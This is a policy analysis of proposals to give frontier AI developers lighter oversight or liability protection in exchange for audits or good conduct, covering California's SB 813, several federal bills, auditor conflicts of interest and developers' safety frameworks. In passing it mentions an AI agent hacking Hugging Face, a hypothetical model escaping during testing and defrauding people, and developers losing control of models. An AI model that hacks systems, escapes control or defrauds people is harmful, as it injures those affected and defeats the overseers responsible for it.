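At a hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption, which would protect developers but not the companies that use their models. The committee approved the bill 10 to 0. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the amended version, which stalled later that year. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's co-founder, said a new version would change the type of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025).

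| Version | Who would designate certifiers | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Affirmative defense |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |
| September 2026, signed | Government Operations Agency | The same |

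Dropping the presumption did not win over the industry. TechNet, a trade association, had opposed the 2025 bill because it wanted California to rely on established standards bodies. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), TechNet objects that the January version "lacks clear incentives." The criticism was fair because the program was voluntary and had just lost its main reward.

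The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the clause on evidence among amendments made in response to comments from interested groups. The clause gives developers little. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed a good standard. The clause could even help a plaintiff. If an auditor had warned the developer in the hospital's case about its broken filter, the hospital would want the jury to see the auditor's report.

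The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. Developers do not have to hire one, and failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a company liable. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

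California has therefore created a way to recognize qualified auditors, which other laws could later use. It has not created a safe harbor.

### Dean Ball's proposal

Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, makes the fullest argument for the original bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His plan resembles the first version of SB 813. A government commission would license several competing private bodies, each with its own standards, to audit participating developers once a year.

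The first version of SB 813 protected developers from liability for almost any injury that a certified model caused, while Ball's plan would protect a developer only when someone else misuses its model. If a model escaped during testing and began defrauding people, the developer would remain liable under Ball's plan. A developer would also lose protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. In the hospital's case, the lawsuit would depend on whether ignoring a broken filter was grossly negligent or merely careless.

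Ball also suggests that a legislature could limit full protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage, with a rebuttable presumption or no protection above that. This would suit frontier AI better than an unlimited safe harbor, because developers would still face the threat of a lawsuit over the largest disasters.

The proposals also differ in what the certifier examines. Ball favors entity-based regulation, in which certifiers look at a company's research, internal processes and all of its models, because models change too often to regulate one at a time. In April 2025, California's senators instead specified that certifiers would certify particular models and applications, not companies. FDA's precertification pilot supports the senators' approach, since its reviewers still needed evidence about each product after they had appraised the company. A certifier could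 do both, but it would cost more.

Ball argues against lawsuits mainly by comparing AI to electricity and telephones. If a criminal commits fraud by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. AI will have so many uses, he says, that making developers pay for every misuse would be like making them pay for the harms of civilization. He also fears that one unpredictable verdict could set the US industry back by months.

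The comparison is limited because a phone company does not normally listen to calls, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for people making them. Ball himself lists usage monitoring among the tasks for which only developers can take primary responsibility. Protecting a developer from liability for misuse seems reasonable if it could not have prevented the misuse, but harder to justify if it could easily have done so.

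### Other states

Fathom has promoted independent verification organizations beyond California, and Connecticut has gone furthest. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) creates a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verifiers. Fathom says that companies whose products pass will gain "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits, and that a University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot. The pilot starts on July 1, 2027, according to the auditing firm BABL AI.

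The evaluation could be useful if it compares verified products with similar products from companies that did not take part. Otherwise a selection effect could make verification look better than it is.

| State | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Law signed in April 2026 | Orders a study of verification organizations, including whether to license them |
| Ohio | H.B. 628 | Would license verifiers and give verified developers a rebuttable presumption |
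| Minnesota | SF 4636 | Would license verifiers |

The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* set a deadline of November 1, 2026, for the study. The description of the presumption in Ohio's bill comes from Citizen Portal's summary of testimony. A supporter told Ohio legislators that schools and health-care buyers might prefer products with a verifier's mark, much as buyers look for the Underwriters Laboratories mark on electrical goods. If so, companies might seek verification even without a legal reward.

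Some states protect companies that follow a recognized risk-management standard, without involving a certifier. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, is one example. It gives a company a defense if the company discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognized framework, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so the defense does not block a lawsuit like the hospital's.

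Colorado's 2024 AI act offered a similar defense to companies that found and corrected their own violations. The state amended the act in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, so the 2024 wording may no longer describe what protects a company there.

These defenses are cheap for companies to use, and a legislature can keep them current by referring to the latest version of a standard. But NIST's framework describes how to manage risk and doesn't set a minimum that companies must meet. A careless company with good paperwork could claim to follow it just as a careful one could, and nobody would check until the attorney general brought a case.

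### Certifiers competing to be lenient

A developer that can choose its certifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly such a system can work. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative at 473 plants, which the researchers ran with the state regulator. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the usual system, and the researchers made four changes for the rest.

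1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the researchers found from their own measurements that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported many readings just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed, and the plants reduced their pollution.

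The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one helped. It does show that auditors can be dishonest without a contract that rewards dishonesty, since an auditor in Gujarat only had to expect that a plant would hire someone else after a bad report. SB 813 prohibits payments that depend on the result of an assessment, but the Gujarat auditors could have complied with that rule and still falsified their reports. The bill lets the assessed company pay its auditor at market rates and does not stop the company from choosing a different auditor next time.

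The pressure could be stronger in frontier AI. An auditor with five clients of equal size would lose a fifth of its income if one left. AI evaluators already depend on developers for other resources. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face using credits that OpenAI paid for, at a cost of $400,000. This does not show that METR was lenient, but a smaller evaluator might not be able to afford such an investigation if the company stopped paying.

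Under Ball's proposal, if the government revoked a certifier's license for negligence, all of that certifier's clients would lose their protection from liability. Careful developers would therefore avoid a certifier known to be lax.

Revoking a certifier's license might work in an industry with hundreds of companies and a dozen certifiers. With six developers and two certifiers, it could remove protection from half the industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Officials might hesitate, as the FAA did with Boeing, though they would have less reason to because developers could keep operating without protection from lawsuits, whereas airlines cannot fly uncertified planes.

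A more direct remedy, modeled on Gujarat, would be for the government to assign certifiers and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. Anthropic moved partway toward this by suggesting government or pooled funding for evaluators in a policy proposal quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Repeating the measurements would be harder than in Gujarat, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, while two engineers who test the same chimney should get similar readings. The government could still ask a second evaluator to rerun the first one's tests and investigate large differences.

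### Victims without a remedy

Protection from liability moves the cost of an accident from the company to the person hurt. Judiciary Committee staff gave the example of a fleet operator that notices serious problems in certified self-driving software and puts its cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could recover nothing from the operator or the developer under the first version of SB 813. The committee's amendments partly fixed this by removing the operator's protection and letting the family challenge the developer's.

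Ball replies that lawsuits compensate victims poorly. Victims receive only about half of the money that defendants pay in injury cases, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. In the federal program for people injured by vaccines, an estimated 85 percent reaches victims. But that program pays from a fund, and Ball proposes no such fund for AI. A victim who receives half of an award is better off than one who has no claim. A legislature that wanted to limit lawsuits could answer much of this objection by requiring certified developers to pay into a compensation fund.

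The threat of a lawsuit also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a safety fix costs $3 million, and skipping it creates a 5 percent chance of $100 million in damage that a court would make the developer pay for. Skipping the fix has an expected cost of $5 million, so the developer should make the fix. If a presumption meant that only half of such lawsuits succeeded, the expected cost would fall to $2.5 million, and the fix would no longer be worth the money to the developer. With a complete defense, the developer would save nothing by making the fix.

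A certifier could restore the incentive by requiring the fix, but only if it knew about the problem, and developers find many problems before outsiders do. Liability covers these problems automatically, which makes it a useful backup to certification, and giving it up would be a significant loss. Ball's exception for gross negligence would keep some of this benefit.

### Certificates that go out of date

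A certificate describes a model or company at one moment. Ball observes that developers update their models almost weekly, so a developer that passed an annual audit could release about fifty updates before the next one. Most would be harmless, but a certifier would need to decide in advance which ones required another review. The first version of SB 813 required each certifier to set thresholds for making that decision. The FDA's change control plans offer one template, although a developer cannot easily predict what a much more capable model will do.

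Private certifiers can revise their tests without waiting for a legislature, which is why supporters prefer them to technical requirements written into statute. But certifiers need good tests, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A poor test causes more harm when passing it brings legal protection. The same group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people."

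Illinois has avoided this danger by requiring annual audits of large frontier developers without offering protection from lawsuits in return.

### Small firms

Certification costs small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $500,000 audit would equal 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 10 percent for a startup that earns $5 million. A startup that went without a certificate might lose customers if schools and hospitals came to expect one, even though certification was voluntary. It could also face lawsuits that its larger, certified rivals were protected from.

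Ball hopes that some certifiers would specialize in startups or in models that anyone can download and modify. SB 813 requires the state agency to consult startups as appropriate and to accept audits done for other purposes if they meet the same requirements, which could reduce the cost. A legislature could also subsidize small applicants. This objection matters less for a trusted-developer regime limited to frontier AI developers, who can all afford an audit. For them, the conflict of interest is the more serious problem.

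### Answers to the six questions

1. **What does the entry test measure, and against whom?** It measures whether a developer or its model meets a private certifier's standard. Neither Ball nor SB 813 would have certifiers compare a developer with its competitors.

2. **What oversight does the government give up?** It gives up some of the pressure that lawsuits put on developers. The first SB 813 would have blocked nearly all injury and property claims over certified models, while Ball would block only those arising from misuse by others. The signed law blocks none.

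3. **What baseline oversight remains?** Developers still have to follow other laws, including California's SB 53. Under Ball's plan, they also remain liable for gross negligence and for harm from their own use of a model.

4. **Who checks members afterward, and with whose data?** The certifier does, largely with information from the developer that pays it. Under the first SB 813, the attorney general would have relied on the certifiers' own audits and annual reports to supervise them.

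5. **What triggers removal, and does it happen?** A certifier can withdraw a certificate from a developer that breaks its standards, and the government can remove a certifier for negligence, dishonesty or lost independence. California has yet to write its criteria for designating verifiers, and Connecticut's pilot has not begun, so neither state has tested this.

6. **Does the law authorize it?** Only in part. An agency cannot cancel people's right to sue, so a safe harbor needs a statute. Connecticut has authorized a modest benefit in court for a pilot program. California has authorized the verifiers and left the courts to decide what their audits are worth.

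## Federal waivers and company-level supervision in the United States

California and Connecticut can change what counts as evidence in their own courts, but only the federal government can relax federal rules. An agency could waive a particular rule for a single developer for a fixed time, as Senator Ted Cruz has proposed. Federal supervisors could also monitor a whole company continuously and treat it more leniently when it cooperates, as bank examiners sometimes do. Congress has enacted neither approach for frontier AI, and the main federal proposals of 2026 would mostly add oversight.

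### The SANDBOX Act

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product without following some of the usual rules. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill in September 2025 to create one for AI. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) run the sandbox. Any company under US jurisdiction could apply if it had a US business or planned to set one up.

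The bill would have let companies ask for relief from agency rules and guidance, including rules Congress had ordered an agency to write, but not from statutes. It therefore would not have removed the main legal obstacle to FDA's precertification program.

Suppose an FAA rule stops a company from testing AI-controlled delivery drones over a town.

1. **Application.** The company names the rule, explains how its drones would benefit people or the economy, and describes the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. These must include any risks to health and safety, of economic damage, and of unfair or deceptive trade practices.
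2. **Agency review.** OSTP sends the application to FAA within 14 days. FAA then has 90 days to weigh the benefits against the risks, and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it does not object.
3. **Appeal.** If FAA refuses, the company can appeal to OSTP, which has 60 days to decide and can overrule FAA.
4. **Agreement.** The company signs an agreement on how it will limit the risks. It must report any harm to consumers within 72 hours.

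The White House could therefore overrule the FAA about five and a half months after the company applied, plus the time the company took to write its appeal. OSTP would have the final say, according to Lawfare. Its director could propose a waiver without a company's request, then decide whether an agency's reasons for refusing it were good enough.

A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years. OSTP would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and could not correct the breach. A company that broke its agreement during the term would have at least 30 days to correct the breach. If it failed, OSTP could revoke the waiver but would not have to.

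Cruz has said that a sandbox "is not a free pass," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages, and a company with a waiver would still have to obey every rule the waiver did not cover. The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter opposing the SANDBOX Act. PolicySoup's page on the bill lists it as still in committee.

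### What a waiver rewards

Under the bill, a company could get a waiver by promising to manage risk, without having demonstrated safety. An applicant would have to describe any criminal conviction of the company, its senior managers or its directors, but nothing else about its past, and a conviction would not disqualify it. An agency could consider an applicant's safety record when deciding whether to believe its promises, but the bill does not require this. OSHA, by contrast, visits a worksite and checks its injury rates before granting it any exemption.

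Renewal comes closer to earned autonomy, because a company that had broken its agreement could lose its waiver. But if the agreement required too little, a company could comply fully and still cause more harm than the waived rule would have allowed.

The bill's definition of risk also suits ordinary consumer products better than frontier AI. A health and safety risk is one "likely to cause" injury, death or serious illness. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a model helps someone start an epidemic might not meet that definition. Applicants would also have to describe other foreseeable risks, but the bill directs agencies to weigh only the three listed kinds against the benefits.

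A waiver for one company could eventually end a rule for everyone. Each year OSTP would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them, and Congress could vote on the list under a fast procedure. This evidence would be subject to a selection effect, because the companies with waivers would be those that chose to apply, persuaded an agency or the White House, and signed agreements tailored to their products. Their good results would not show that other companies could operate safely without the rule.

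### Regulating the company instead of the model

Frontier AI may need rules that apply to a company across its products. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the main case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Entity-based regulation applies to companies based on their characteristics, and covers how they work as well as what they build. Their sample statute would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI.

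Most existing proposals instead base oversight on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this misses some powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, which outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics. Its training almost certainly used less than the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

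Training computation is also hard to count. Lawmakers would have to decide whether it includes the computing a developer uses to generate training data, or to repeat part of a training run that crashed. Two states might decide differently, and a developer could arrange its work to stay just under the threshold. The list of companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI changes more slowly than the models do, and a legislator can understand it without technical help.

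Some dangers also have little to do with any particular model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Testing the finished model would not reveal either problem.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. A bank can quickly make a safe product risky by mismanaging itself, whereas a drug company can do little to make a drug more dangerous after shipping it. Developers that run models on their own computers are more like banks, because they keep changing the models and their safeguards. The comparison is weaker for models that anyone can download, since the developer has little control over them after release.

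A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Banking law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one. Evasion would also be easy to spot because so few companies work at the frontier. A more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheap models from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier.

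Their argument does not require lighter treatment for well-behaved companies. They do not specify companies' duties, which could range from public disclosure to inspection as intensive as that of nuclear plants. But a regulator that examined the whole company would have much of the information it needed to treat developers differently. It would still have to test individual models, as the FDA's pilot showed.

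### Lighter oversight for forthcoming companies

Wills, writing for the research organization GovAI, describes a statute that would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

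The supervisors could decide when and how to intervene. Wills argues that this encourages cooperation, because companies know that sharing information and responding to concerns "can lead to lighter-touch oversight."

Giving leniency to developers that report their problems would reward openness, which is not the same as safety. It would also give them less reason to hide problems, an advantage over OSHA's test, which gives managers a reason to record fewer injuries. But a developer could report many small faults to build trust while keeping quiet about a large one, and supervisors would need their own evidence to detect this.

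Discretion also makes it hard for outsiders to tell earned leniency from favoritism. No published rule would specify how much openness a company needed to show or what it would get in return. Wills accepts that supervisors might act arbitrarily and that companies might not know how to comply. NRC officials watched the Davis-Besse plant less closely because they thought well of its owner, and they recorded no formal decision that anyone could challenge.

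Supervisors can also be too strict without explaining why. In its August 2026 plan for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly stopping releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

### Bank supervision and Silicon Valley Bank

Wills traces supervision to banking, where examiners have wide access to internal records and can demand changes without first proving in court that a bank has broken a rule. US banking law also contains a small earned autonomy program. A bank with good ratings, enough capital and less than $3 billion in assets can generally go 18 months between full examinations instead of 12. Larger banks do not qualify, however well they perform, because their failure could do more damage. The same reasoning would rule out lighter oversight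 for frontier AI developers.

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows that supervisors need more than access and discretion. The bank served technology companies and had invested much of their deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank before it could lose the further $100 billion it expected customers to withdraw the next day.

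That April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank. It found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was, and had not made it fix the problems they found quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review called the supervisors' approach too deliberative, because they kept gathering evidence when they should have acted.

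The review also blamed a shift in policy. Congress and the Federal Reserve had relaxed the rules for banks of this size in 2018 and 2019, and staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing one. The bank then tripled in size within two years, but supervision was slow to tighten.

The bank got lighter rules because of its size, not its record, so this was not a failure of earned autonomy. It more directly shows a risk of discretion, because a supervisor who can choose when to act can also keep delaying, especially when superiors want lighter supervision. One failure also does not prove that bank supervision does not work, since banks that supervisors saved from trouble rarely make the news.

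AI supervisors could have even less time, because a developer's models might improve substantially while officials were still discussing a finding about the previous version. The government protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors after the bank failed, but it could not retrieve a dangerous model after thieves had copied it. AI supervisors would therefore need fixed deadlines for acting on serious findings, even if they kept some discretion over minor ones.

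### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to Trahan's office (*Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). The bill's July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) classifies developers of the most powerful models partly by their finances.

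| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus an assessment by a licensed verifier of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

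A good record would not move a developer to a lower tier. Suppose one company has earned $6 billion, spent $12 billion and never had a serious incident, while another has earned $2 billion, spent $4 billion and twice lost control of a model. The first company would face the stricter assessment. Earnings and spending make some sense as a rough measure of how much harm a company could do, but they don't measure how careful it is.

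The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. It would have to consider factors such as inflation and the cost of training models, and the new thresholds would apply to every developer.

A bad record could add to a developer's burdens. Verifiers would need a procedure for prescribing corrective action when they found a deficiency. According to Lori Trahan's office, developers could also be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict their activities to address an imminent catastrophic risk.

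The bill directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks by regulation. If Congress passed both this bill and the SANDBOX Act as written, a developer could ask OSTP to waive those requirements. The developer would still have to publish a framework, because that duty is in the bill itself, but the framework could be weaker than other developers'. Congress could prevent this by excluding frontier safety rules from the sandbox.

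Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the House by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the AI policy publication Transformer.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

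Transformer describes two stronger proposals, neither of which is law. Like the FRONTIER Act, both would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

In September 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). On December 3, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, he announced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Because the requirement applies to the model, a developer with an excellent record would still have to apply each time. Officials might trust its evidence more and decide sooner, but they would not be obliged to.

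The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, which is close to the opposite of a safe harbor. None of these measures depends on a developer's record. Evaluators might look harder at a company where they had already found problems, but they would also be placed in companies with no known problems.

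### Plans from ARI and Anthropic's chief executive

ARI's plan would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would have to meet federal safety standards, and government examiners would check that they did.

Safety incidents and whistleblowers' reports could prompt extra examinations, and findings about automated research could lead to stricter reporting. A good record would bring no comparable benefit. ARI states that no examination result would ever give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability. Private verifiers might later take over some of the examinations, but only once the government had certified that enough of them were qualified, regardless of the developer's own conduct.

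ARI's fictional account of a company, Unicorn AI, shows how the plan might work. A team of 10 to 12 examiners works permanently at the company, much as Federal Reserve staff do at the largest banks. Unicorn tells them 45 days before it starts using a new model internally, and separate government specialists have 30 days to test it. The specialists find that the model is better at cyberattacks than Unicorn's tests had shown, and that it has crossed a threshold in Unicorn's safety framework. Unicorn gets seven days to propose a remedy and cannot use the model in the meantime.

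Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had no such deadline or automatic halt. The examiners also estimate how much of Unicorn's research is done by AI and compare their estimate with the company's own reports, which would help to catch a developer that was selectively open. This supervision requires a large staff. Unicorn is the twelfth company to come under the rules, and teams of that size at all twelve would need 120 to 144 people, not counting the specialists who test models.

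ARI's approach resembles the NRC's original process, in which every plant got a minimum level of inspection and weaker plants got more. If a company went beyond the minimum and showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the government could require it of everyone in the next round of standards. This would spread good practice, but a company might hesitate to demonstrate an expensive safeguard that it could then never drop. On the other hand, it might welcome a requirement that made its rivals pay for the same safeguard.

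In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would depend on how much stronger the new model was, not on the developer's past conduct, and none of the other measures rewards good conduct either.

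### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, Axios reported in December 2026. The charge has some basis, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all published plans for federal legislation, according to ARI. Large companies may benefit from rules that burden everyone because they can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new competitor cannot.

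One reply is that these rules would not burden every company. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high spending threshold spares startups and reduces the pressure toward a market with only a few companies. Amodei's plan would also restrict Anthropic, and delaying much stronger models would set back the leading company most. This answers much of the objection about small firms, but it is less convincing for a company that has just raised enough money to compete, because that company would face the full rules before it had its rivals' revenue.

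Earned autonomy would make this problem worse because established companies have longer records to show. Thompson raised the same objection to the FDA's precertification plan. If a good record brought faster approval, the rules would favor the companies that had helped write them. The 2026 proposals largely avoid this because they offer little or no reward for a good record.

Wills warns that capture can also happen after a law passes, if supervisors become too deferential. But he argues that public service and the power to make important decisions can attract good people despite the lower pay, and that none of supervision's risks is serious enough to rule it out.

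ARI proposes better protections than trust in examiners' character. It would rotate examiners between companies and restrict them from taking jobs at developers they had examined. Private verifiers would receive their fees through a government fund, and the government would cap the share of their income that could come from any one developer. But rotation would lose some of what examiners learn, because ARI also expects a team to learn over two years which of a company's tests are rigorous, and a new team would have to learn this again.

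### Answers to the six questions

1. **What does the entry test measure, and against whom?** The SANDBOX Act would have agencies judge whether the benefits of a company's plan outweighed its risks, without comparing the company with others. Supervision has no entry test. Computing, spending or revenue would decide which developers it covered.

2. **What oversight does the government give up?** A waiver would suspend enforcement of the rules it named. Under Wills's proposal, supervisors could ask less of a forthcoming company. The FRONTIER Act would not lower a developer's tier for good conduct, and ARI's plan would keep every developer under examination.

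3. **What baseline oversight remains?** A company with a waiver would still have to follow all other laws and could still face lawsuits from consumers. Under supervision, officials would keep their access to the company and could tighten oversight at any time.

4. **Who checks members afterward, and with whose data?** Companies with waivers would report on themselves soon after the start of each waiver, halfway through and near the end, and OSTP could demand their records. Under ARI's plan, resident examiners and government testers would collect their own evidence. The FRONTIER Act relies on outside auditors and licensed verifiers.

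5. **What triggers removal, and does it happen?** OSTP could revoke a waiver if the company broke its agreement and did not correct the problem. A supervised company has no special status to lose, but supervisors could withdraw any leniency as soon as they lost confidence in it. Nobody has tested either arrangement on frontier AI developers. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors found many of the problems and still acted too late.

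6. **Does the law authorize it?** Not yet. Congress has not passed the SANDBOX Act or any of the three 2026 bills, and the plans from ARI and Amodei would also need legislation. Bank supervisors already have the legal powers that Wills wants for AI.

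## What frontier AI developers can show about their safety

A trusted-developer regime would need an entry test that separates careful AI developers from careless ones. A regulator writing this test today could draw on four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Can a regulator compare companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Written commitments | The developer | Only loosely, because each company defines its own thresholds |
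| Practices confirmed by outsiders | Reviewers whom the developer lets in | Rarely, because few companies have had the same review |
| Model test results | Mostly the developer | Only if someone runs the same tests on every company's models |
| Incident records | Developers, their contractors, victims and journalists | Poorly, because some companies look much harder than others |

### Safety frameworks

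Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

In a typical framework, the company sets a threshold for each dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that crosses it. The 12 frameworks differ in what they include.

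| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Protection of models against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

A regulator who used this as a checklist could miss that two companies include the same element but promise different things. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches one of Google DeepMind's thresholds if its help adds expected harm "at severe scale." A model that helped a novice make a crude poison might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. If both companies reported that their models were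 below their thresholds, the regulator could not conclude that the models were equally safe.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit rating of AI developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These four are half of the eight companies METR had listed as having conditions for stopping development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

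A company may have fair reasons to revise its framework. One written in 2023 had to guess what later models would do, and a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But a regulator should not give up inspections in exchange for a promise that the company can withdraw once keeping it becomes burdensome. The regulator could instead hold each member to the framework that member had when it joined, and require permission for any change that weakens it.

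### Duties under three state laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

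Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. It also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which no other state had required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These laws will give regulators better evidence than voluntary publication did, especially once the Illinois audits begin. But a law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives the company a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found that five developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits, or didn't clearly state who makes the final decision.

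### How outsiders rate the developers

The AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a common scale for developers' safety. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six subjects, including risk assessment and governance. The institute that publishes the index collected public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven experts graded every company on each subject against absolute standards, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades.

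| Developer | Grade | Score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Mistral came last although it signed the whole European code of practice, and Meta came fourth after refusing to sign any of it. This is another reason not to treat a signature as proof of good practice.

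The index partly measures openness, so a secretive company with good internal controls would score badly. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company engaged with the institute's survey. The five companies that returned the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives a company credit and lets it describe practices that reviewers would otherwise not know about.

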